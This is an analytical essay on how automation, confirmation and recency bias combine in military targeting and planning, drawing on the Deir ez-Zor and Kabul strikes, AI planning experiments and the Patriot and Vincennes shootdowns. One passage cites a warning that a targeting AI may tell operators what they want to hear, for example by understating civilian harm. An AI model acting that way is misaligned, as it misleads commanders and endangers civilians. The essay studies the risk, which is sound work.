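On 17 September 2016, the coalition launched air strikes near the eastern Syrian city of Deir ez-Zor against fighters it believed belonged to the Islamic State. The fighters were aligned with the Syrian government. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that the inquiry could confirm 15 deaths from video, while the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights reported 84. Brigadier General Richard Coe's team interviewed more than 70 people and concluded that the decision-makers had acted in good faith and within the law of armed conflict.

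The mistake began two days before the strike, when analysts wrongly labeled a vehicle as belonging to the Islamic State. They followed it to a camp, where people treated it "with deference", and concluded that the whole camp was the Islamic State's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. Deference might show that someone important was in the vehicle, but not which side that person was on, so the conclusion about the camp was no better supported than the original label. The fighters wore no recognizable uniforms or insignia, which made the mistake easier to make and harder to notice. Coe told reporters that "confirmation bias" from the first misidentification had influenced later decisions, according to Air Force Times' *Investigation confirmation bias mistakes led coalition to mistakenly bomb Syrian troops* (2016).

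Some people had noticed contrary evidence before the strike. Dawn's *Big blunders behind botched US-led strike in Syria in September* reports that one analyst saw a tank moving around and typed a message about it. Coe acknowledged that the coalition had missed this warning sign. The attack stopped only after a Russian official called on a hotline to say the aircraft were hitting Syrian forces.

That call could have come before the strike. The coalition had told the Russians that the targets were nine kilometers south of the city's airfield, but they were three and six kilometers away. *US strikes on Syrian troops*, a critical article on the antiwar site World Beyond War, says Coe admitted that accurate information would have led the Russians to warn the coalition. The same article, as reposted by the Libertarian Institute, disputes that confirmation bias explains the strike. It notes that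 an intelligence agency's map in the operations center contradicted the one that supported the decision. The officials involved denied knowing about the contradictory map. If they were telling the truth, they can't have discounted it, although they may have stopped looking too soon.

### What a team adds

The analyst who saw the tank shows why a team can keep a mistaken belief even when one member has the evidence against it. In a statement on the Syrian strike, quoted in DW's *Errors behind US-led coalition strikes on Syrian forces*, U.S. Central Command blamed "missed opportunities" for people on duty to "recognize and voice contrary evidence to decision-makers". In Kabul, the support teams could give the strike cell extra context only through a secure chat. General Said called the result "an aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in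 Kabul drone strike* (2021).

Rank can make this worse. After a junior analyst types "possible tank", someone still has to say that this casts doubt on the target. That means contradicting senior people, perhaps based on a few seconds of video. The analyst may reasonably assume that the senior people know more, and the senior people may take the lack of open objection as agreement. Neither inquiry publicly found that rank silenced anyone, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

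Shared assumptions also make agreement less informative. If three analysts all start from the same label on a vehicle, their agreement about the camp is little better evidence than one analyst's opinion. In the experiment by Tolcott and colleagues, the bias appeared even though participants worked in pairs and could argue with each other. Both members of each pair had read the same scenario, and they had chosen a route together. The experiment did not compare pairs with analysts working alone, so pairing may have reduced the bias without removing it.

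In planning, a commander's stated preference can have a similar effect. Suppose a staff scores two courses of action from 1 to 3 on speed, safety and simplicity. The northern route scores 3, 1 and 2, and the southern route 1, 3 and 2, so both total 6. If the staff knows that the commander likes the northern route, it may decide to count speed double, and the northern route then wins 9 to 7 without anyone falsifying a score. The staff may also spend more time solving the northern route's problems, which makes that route look more feasible, and stop war-gaming the southern route as soon as it fails.

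Commanders are entitled to set priorities, and they often know things their staff does not. If the commander says before the comparison that speed matters most, the staff is following guidance when it doubles the weight for speed. If the staff chooses the weights afterward to produce the answer it expects the commander to want, that is confirmation bias. The final matrix looks the same in both cases, but dates on the drafts can help tell them apart.

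Outsiders can also be too quick to assume that leaders have distorted the evidence. Garamone reports in *DoD Investigation Clears Central Command Intelligence Leaders* that the Defense Department's inspector general investigated allegations that Central Command officials had distorted intelligence and found them unsubstantiated.

### Do investigators see bias only in hindsight?

If Ahmadi's car had contained a bomb, people might have praised the analysts for noticing how carefully the men loaded it. This is a serious objection to the findings on both strikes. The CIA (1999) warns that hindsight distorts evaluations of intelligence work, and the Department of Defense said in its summary of the Kabul inquiry that what is clear now was less clear at the time. Investigators also mostly examine strikes that went wrong, and even an unbiased team will sometimes hit the wrong target. Cheikes and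 colleagues say in a footnote that anecdotal evidence of confirmation bias in intelligence failures may itself be an example of confirmation bias.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the experiments. Nobody knows for certain what caused the Iowa explosion, so the researchers could not judge participants by whether they got the right answer. Tolcott and colleagues balanced the reports before any analyst read them. These studies show that the bias exists among people who do this kind of work, but they can't show that it caused a particular strike.

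The best evidence of bias in a real strike is what people wrote or had in front of them before anyone knew the outcome. The message about the tank meets this standard because someone thought the tank was worth mentioning before the bombs fell. The analysts' reasons in Kabul partly meet it. Careful handling and a closed gate were weak signs of an attack regardless of what the car contained, but Khan's documents include statements witnesses made after the strike, and their memories may have changed. The child in the Kabul footage is the weakest evidence, because investigators who already knew children had died also knew what to look for.

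An inquiry could reduce the problem by showing the footage, mixed with footage from strikes that hit the intended target, to analysts who do not know the outcomes. Only half of them would first read the warning about a white Corolla. If only those who had read it saw explosives in the trunk, expectation would be the likely cause. The warning would still justify some added suspicion of the car, so the investigators would have to judge separately how much. Outsiders can't run this test on the Kabul strike because General Said's full report and the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) are both classified.

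## How do the three biases combine in a staff process?

A staff can start from one wrong automated label and become almost certain of it, even if the software makes no further mistake. Confirmation bias leads the staff to discount evidence against the label, and recency bias can lead it to count the label again each time the software repeats it. Several experiments show that people rely more on advice when it agrees with what they already think, but the rest of this account is inferred from separate studies of each bias. No experiment seems to have measured all three at once.

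### How one bias can feed another

When software tags a compound as a "command post", the intelligence cell that receives the tag starts with that explanation and bases its requests to the drone crew on it. If nobody checks the tag, the cell accepts it through automation bias and then tries to confirm it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software shapes a decision before any person takes part in it. A building that the software ranks fortieth may get no drone time, so the staff never collects the evidence that would have moved it up the list.

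A staff may hold less firmly to a machine's label than to its own guess. In the experiment by Tolcott and colleagues, Army analysts favored reports that supported an enemy route they had chosen themselves. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an older review, which found that confirmation bias is stronger when people have committed themselves to a belief, want a particular conclusion, trust the source or face ambiguous evidence. When a well-regarded system first labels a compound a command post, the staff trusts the source but has not yet committed itself to the label. It becomes committed once it has briefed the commander that the compound is a command post.

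Refreshing a display can make an old label look new, as can editing a database entry. If the display stamps each label with the time of the last refresh, a tag based on Monday's image will look newer than Wednesday's footage of children. Recency bias then strengthens the staff's initial belief instead of overturning it.

Running the software again on a new image may add little evidence. If the software mistakes a water tank on the roof for an antenna mast, it will make the same mistake every day. A second tag is useful evidence only to the extent that the software might have tagged the new image differently.

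A staff can also mistake one source for two. Suppose an analyst reads the software's flag and writes a note that calls the compound a probable command post. The value of the note depends on what the analyst did before writing it:

likelihood ratio of the note = P(note, given a flag on a command post) ÷ P(note, given a flag on a home)

If the analyst opens the footage each time, and writes such a note for 90 of every 100 flagged command posts but only 30 of every 100 flagged homes, the ratio is 90/30, or 3. If the analyst writes the note for every flagged compound without looking further, the ratio is 100/100, or 1. The note can have the same wording in both cases. In the second case, an officer who assumes, perhaps with good reason, that the analyst checked will count a second source that doesn't exist.

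The error can grow as the note travels. The cell puts it in a daily summary, another agency copies the summary into a database, and a later search returns the database entry as a third source. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. People seem bad at noticing it. In research that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite, people grew more confident when redundant opinions agreed but discounted independent opinions that conflicted with each other. A staff with four copies of one flag might therefore feel surer than a staff with two independent reports that partly disagree, even though the second staff has more information.

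### A worked case

In this example, whose figures are invented, the cell starts the day thinking that a compound is equally likely to be a command post or a home. Four items arrive during the day. First, the software flags the compound, which it is four times as likely to do for a command post as for a home. An analyst who has read only the flag then writes a note repeating it. Next, drone footage shows children in the courtyard, which is four times as likely at a home as at a command post. In the evening, the display refreshes and shows the morning's flag with a new time.

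| Item | Correct ratio | Correct odds of a command post | Ratio the staff uses | Staff's odds | Staff's probability | Source of the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 4 | 4:1 | 4 | 4:1 | 80% | None |
| Analyst's note | 1 | 4:1 | 3 | 12:1 | 92% | Automation bias |
| Footage of children | 1/4 | 1:1 | 1/1.5 | 8:1 | 89% | Confirmation bias |
| Refreshed flag | 1 | 1:1 | 2 | 16:1 | 94% | Recency bias |

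The flag and the footage cancel each other out, and the other two items contain no new information. The correct probability is therefore still 50 percent, but the staff ends the day with an estimate of about 94 percent.

The note produces the largest single distortion. The staff's arithmetic mistake is double counting, which can happen just as easily with two human reports. Automation bias caused it here because the analyst accepted the flag instead of doing the check that would have justified a ratio of 3. The refreshed flag is also double counted. This shows recency bias only if the staff gave the flag extra weight because it came at the end of the day. If the staff would have given a repeat at noon the same weight, it only failed to recognize a duplicate.

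No single error is enough to produce near certainty. The staff would end at 75 percent with only the mistake about the note, 73 percent with only the discounted footage, and 67 percent with only the refreshed flag. Any two of the errors together would leave it between 84 and 89 percent. If the commander requires at least 90 percent to approve a strike, correcting any one of the three errors would have kept the staff below that threshold. An investigator who examined the errors separately might conclude that none of them mattered much.

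The example assumes that each error has a fixed size, so the errors multiply but no bias makes another one worse. In a real staff, one bias could strengthen another. A staff that is 92 percent sure may dismiss the footage of the children more readily than one that is 80 percent sure. If the less certain staff had counted the footage as 1/2.5 instead of 1/1.5, preventing the mistake about the note would have brought the final figure down to 76 percent instead of 84. But the belief-adjustment model predicts the opposite, because in that model a contrary report reduces a strong belief by more than a weak one. Experiments are needed to determine the direction and size of any such effect.

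### Advice that agrees with a first judgment

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both automation bias and selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what a person already believes. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not follow the prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

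A second study varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers found no selective adherence in a third study, with Dutch civil servants, and suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made officials more careful.

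Selective adherence matters for targeting because people can turn evenly spread software errors into uneven harm. Suppose a system wrongly flags ten homes in a district that a staff considers hostile and ten in one it considers friendly. If the staff accepts nine of the flags in the first district but only four in the second, more than twice as many errors go uncorrected in the first.

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports similar behavior in an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and explanations did not affect their trust. The researchers concluded that officers' discretion might catch some faulty recommendations, but that a fair system could not be relied on to correct officers' own biases.

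Agreement between an officer and a system deserves some weight. If they judge independently and each judgment has a likelihood ratio of 4, their agreement justifies moving from even odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. The staff in the worked case reached the same figure without justification. But when an officer and a system look at the same blurred image, their judgments may not be independent, because both may make the same mistake.

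Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied shared mistakes of this kind among 28 people who work in pathology, most with long experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a real AI model. The researchers examined cases in which the participant was wrong both times. When the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the person's first one, and both erred in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the person's own 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

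This suggests that the participants relied more on wrong advice when it resembled their own error. However, the comparison is imperfect because the researchers required a shared direction of error only for the close estimates and selected cases partly based on the final answer. It is also hard to determine statistically which of two numbers influenced the answer when they are close together.

Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI agreed with a physician's wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. A reviewer who has already made the same mistake as the software is therefore a weak safeguard, even if they regularly overrule it in other cases.

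In the newest of these experiments, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues asked 81 people without medical training to diagnose short written cases, hear a scripted AI recommendation and decide again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the AI contradicted them, but in only 1.2 percent when it agreed. Most of this gap would be expected without any bias, because people have no obvious reason to abandon an answer that has just been endorsed. The more interesting result is that their confidence rose after agreement but barely changed after contradiction. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so the results can't show whether people were wrong to change their diagnosis or to keep it.

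### When the biases oppose each other

Automation bias and confirmation bias reinforce each other only when the software agrees with the staff. When they disagree, automation bias favors the software's answer and confirmation bias favors the staff's own.

Suppose a cell has watched a compound for a week and is 80 percent sure that it is a home. A system then flags it as a command post, and such a flag is 16 times as likely for a command post as for a home. The odds of a command post should rise from 1:4 to 16:4, a probability of 80 percent. If the cell decides that the software must have misread the roof and treats the flag as only twice as likely for a command post, its estimate rises to just 33 percent, and it wrongly continues to treat the compound as a home. This looks like algorithm aversion, but the cell might have dismissed a human source in the same way. To find out whether distrust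 of software was the cause, a researcher would have to show the cell the same flag on a compound that it already suspected.

Which bias prevails seems to depend partly on how confident people are in their own judgment. Rosbach and colleagues discuss a study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists who rated their expertise more highly were more skeptical of AI suggestions that differed from their own opinions. The people in the self-diagnosis experiment had little expertise, and they switched nearly half the time. But experts do not always keep to their first judgment. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice far from their initial view, yet cites research in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first.

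Time pressure may also shift people's reliance from their own first estimate to the AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, a ten-second countdown made participants rely more on the AI overall but weakened the link between that reliance and their own first estimate. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a compatible result: people given 25 seconds rejected wrong AI predictions more often than people given 10. A hurried staff might therefore become less attached to its own first view and more dependent on the software's, which would be an improvement only if the software's view were better.

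Opposing biases can make a person's overall acceptance rate look well judged. Suppose a system is right in 70 of 100 recommendations. An officer accepts all 50 that match expectations and 20 of the 50 that don't, choosing those 20 no better than chance. The officer has accepted 70 recommendations, as many as were right. But if the system is equally accurate whether or not its recommendations match expectations, about 21 of the accepted ones are wrong and about 21 of the rejected ones are right.

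Recency bias can either strengthen or offset a staff's reluctance to believe contrary evidence. If the footage of children had arrived last in the worked case, the staff would have given it extra weight as the latest report, which would have offset some of their reluctance to believe it. Adelman's work with Patriot officers is the closest there is to a direct test of this pair of biases. The officers resisted the latest information only when they could explain it away.

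People also form early impressions of the software itself. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. This links automation bias with primacy rather than recency. An analyst whose first month with a system goes well could be slow to react when its performance declines, even if the recent failures are better evidence of how it performs now.

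The table separates the links that researchers have tested from those that rest on combining different studies.

| Link | Direct evidence | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People rely more on advice that fits their first judgment | Experiments with police officers, pathology staff and physicians | That targeting staffs do the same |
| An earlier judgment can block the effect of the latest report | Experiments with Patriot officers | That a judgment supplied by software has the same effect |
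| An automated label directs what a staff looks for | None; Tolcott and colleagues studied analysts' own first choices | The whole link |
| A new date gives an old label more weight | Only in language models that rank text, as tested by Fang and colleagues | The effect on analysts |
| A staff counts a flag and a note derived from it as two sources | Research on redundant opinions, but not on automated flags | That it happens in targeting, and how often |

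### From mission analysis to the choice of a plan

Planning involves more steps than choosing a single target, so these errors have more chances to develop. Suppose an unconfirmed report suggests that the enemy will defend a bridge on the southern route, and the staff correctly puts the chance at 60 percent. The northern route would succeed 80 percent of the time if the enemy is at the bridge and 30 percent of the time if it is not. The southern route would succeed 40 percent of the time if the enemy is there and 90 percent of the time if it is not. Overall, each route has a 60 percent chance of success.

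Suppose software drafts the mission analysis and states as fact that the enemy will defend the bridge. The planners war-game both routes against that enemy, and the northern route wins by 80 percent to 40. The commander sees an intelligence estimate, a war game and a decision matrix that favor the north, but all three depend on the same unconfirmed report. The war game is not evidence that the enemy will defend the bridge, because the planners built that assumption into it.

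Language models make this kind of mistake. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty of them on mission analysis. The researchers gave each model ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for a staff brief of up to 3,000 words. Some reports in the documents were marked unconfirmed, and some figures conflicted. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for what a sound brief should contain or avoid.

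The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a planner would have to infer. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. The models did especially badly at identifying what the commander still needed to find out, with a pass rate of 31 percent. This part of mission analysis should prompt a staff to look for evidence that could prove it wrong.

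The models also made about four mistakes per brief that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the part of the brief on known facts, they made the listed mistake in 44 percent of the cases where it was possible. The next staff section may read only the brief, which doesn't show when a sentence rests on a doubtful report. An omission is even harder to notice. If the brief leaves out a contrary report, the error can survive even if the planners are free of confirmation bias, because they never saw the report.

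Another language model graded the briefs. To check its grades, four trained planners graded a sample of 190 items, and the model agreed with the majority on 78 percent of the items that had one. It agreed on only 64 percent of the items about the most serious mistakes, so the figures for mistakes are less certain than those for coverage. The planners also often disagreed with each other. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by people for comparison, so their results don't show that a human staff would do better. They also tested only mission analysis. They infer from how planning works that its errors carry into later steps, but they didn't measure this.

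A staff's preference could also influence the software's output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may produce answers its operators want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. If planners' input to a model reveals that the commander likes the northern route, a comparison favoring that route may partly reflect that input. The planners could then mistake their own preference for independent support.

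### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared plans from AI tools with plans from officers in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Developers watched crews work without AI and built tools for them in two weeks. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them.

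Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in about 16 minutes. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, reported an even larger difference, with the machines producing 30 times as many options. But Claude said some of the software's options were not viable. To illustrate the kind of error, he described software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. An officer who knows the weapon can quickly catch that error if someone checks the weather.

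The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as people. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so one fault must have caused at least two-thirds of the invalid ones. A commander who sees fifty options that all rely on the same weapon might conclude that the weapon is a good choice, when all fifty could contain the same error.

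The volume also limits checking. If 30 percent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, an hour's work would include 1,800 bad ones. No crew could examine every solution, so it would have to rely on the software's ranking, which would invite automation bias, or on a quick sense of which options look right, which would invite confirmation bias.

In September 2025, DASH 3 tested AI tools on broader problems, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a drifting Navy ship. The Air Force itself judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those from the American, Canadian and British personnel. The personnel typically took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90 percent faster.

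This is good evidence that software can draft plans quickly and well, but the comparison favored the software in several ways. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for the human participants in general. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said the organizers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read all of it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out.

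The organizers monitored the outputs for hallucinations (false or irrelevant material presented as sound) and found none. Weather, which had exposed errors in DASH 2, was again a weak point of the simulation. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that staff had to add its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. If they did, their opinions of AI could have raised or lowered the scores.

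The participants' trust grew during the experiment. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been skeptical, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the operators a good starting point. Her judgment may be accurate, but confirmation bias can set in if officers improve the software's draft without asking whether a quite different plan would be better. Officers who first use a tool when it performs well may also be like Nourani's participants, who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses.

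The published results measure the speed and quality of plans. To measure the combined biases, the Air Force would also have to plant errors in some drafts, count how many the officers caught, and compare their final plans with those of officers who started without a draft. The Air Force could also vary whether the planted errors matched what the officers already expected.

Later experiments have continued to emphasize speed. The Air Force held a larger event, MASH, in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. In the DASH experiment that ended in September 2026, a Space Force officer led a joint crew, and researchers collected data on the crew's workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a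 well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' mental resources, according to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026). The effect on bias depends on whether commanders let operators spend the saved time checking the software's plans or give them more plans to approve.

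## What went wrong with Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988?

In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system wrongly reported incoming missiles. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew believed was diving to attack, although the ship's radar system showed it climbing. The Patriot cases mainly involved crews accepting a machine's error, whereas the Vincennes case mainly involved people misreporting correct data, so teaching crews to trust machines less would not have prevented all three shootdowns. Faulty equipment, rules and training also contributed, and in at least one case the crew had almost no way to check the system.

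### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. An operator must authorize each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, gives its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where it is easier to misclassify a target. Early studies Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to control every step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley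 thinks the Army came out of that war far too confident in the automatic mode.

The automation had benefits. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense in the 2003 invasion of Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile.

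That ratio makes even a very good classifier unreliable. Suppose the system is 1,000 times as likely to report a missile when the object is a missile as when it is a friendly aircraft. If the crew starts from odds of 1 to 4,000 that the object is a missile, a missile report raises the odds to only 1,000 to 4,000, a probability of 20 percent. A crew that had just been warned of an attack could reasonably start from much higher odds, but a crew trained to treat every report as true would ignore the base rate.

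### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed its two-man crew as they returned to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The aircraft had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

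The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. They had about one minute to decide. They queried the object with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer and fired.

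Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the criteria in its computer were very broad. They covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the Tornado fit them as it descended toward its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter.

The IFF check failed because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery was querying in Mode 4, which is encrypted, and had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes.

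The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

This was hardly a commission error, because the crew had almost no evidence against the classification. Their best remaining check was to wait, because according to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice recognizing false alarms. U.S. Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed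 the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Later in the invasion, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit a nearby US Navy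 F/A-18, killing the pilot.

This was partly automation bias, because people acted on a false track. But the launch came from a misunderstanding about what the order would do. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An officer who doubted the track and wanted more time to examine it could have given the same order, with the same result. The commanders had added a human check without making clear to the person responsible which action would fire the missile.

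An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director because it concluded there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias. If the board was right, the failure to abort was a clearer case of automation bias than the order that caused the launch.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This made another mistaken launch less likely, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives. The batteries did not face that problem because no more missiles came.

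### How much of this was over-trust?

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defense systems did not share information well enough. Finally, Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its operators had been taught to trust the software.

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Criteria too broad | False track caused by interference |
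| Missing identification | Faulty IFF on the aircraft, no Mode 1 codes, poor communications | Not the trigger, because the system was tracking a missile that did not exist |
| Training and procedures | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | The same training, plus an order whose effect the director did not foresee |
| Over-trust at the time | Crew did not wait to see whether the track changed | Staff acted on the false track and did not abort |

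Hawley gives over-trust more weight than the British board did, but he blames the Army more than the crews. After 1991, the Army reduced Patriot operators' training and experience, and it judged them mainly on set drills. A general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert under those conditions, and an operator who rarely controls the system directly will also be slower to understand it in an emergency. Requiring human approval does not solve this, because the operator can approve the wrong target. According to Kahn and colleagues, this happened in some of the 2003 incidents, when Patriot was in semi-automatic mode.

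Hawley is not neutral, since he had been warning the Army about Patriot for years. But he wrote his main warning in 1992, so hindsight can't have shaped it. Hawley says a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the warning had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

The Army has since increased oversight of launch decisions and now teaches operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He wants to keep the automatic mode, because operators who trusted it too little could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack.

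### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

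Fogarty could compare what the crew believed with what the ship's combat system had measured, using evidence that investigators of military mistakes seldom get. The system, Aegis, combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. Its tapes recorded the airliner's movements second by second and what many of the operators did at their consoles, but not what the captain and his two senior officers had on theirs.

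The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airport where the airliner took off. Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The airliner was also 27 minutes late, so it did not match the schedule the crew checked.

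An operator first entered the aircraft as "unknown-assumed enemy". A less redacted copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that the regional task force's guidance prescribed this label for "all" tracks from Iran. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, ordered a correction. The crew began with an assumption of hostility that somebody would have to disprove, even though the label was not based on anything specific to this aircraft.

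The next error came from IFF. The airliner was transmitting code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor briefly saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator gave the aircraft that label on the large display.

The signal was probably real but came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but his IFF indicator did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so it kept monitoring the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Aegis never linked a Mode II signal to the airliner.

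Later evidence seemed to fit the identification as an F-14, because the aircraft kept coming and did not respond to repeated radio warnings. But the warnings did not clearly specify which aircraft they were meant for, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but he was also dealing with the gunboats, a jammed gun, and a ship turning so sharply that equipment fell off the desks.

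In the last half minute or so before deciding to fire, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. The table compares the recorded altitudes with what different crew members remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
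| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 nautical miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

The airliner did not descend before the missiles hit it. Fogarty found that it passed through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after impact, as it fell, so some of the low altitudes people reported may be genuine readings that they remembered as coming earlier. But that can't explain the reports of a descent before the launch.

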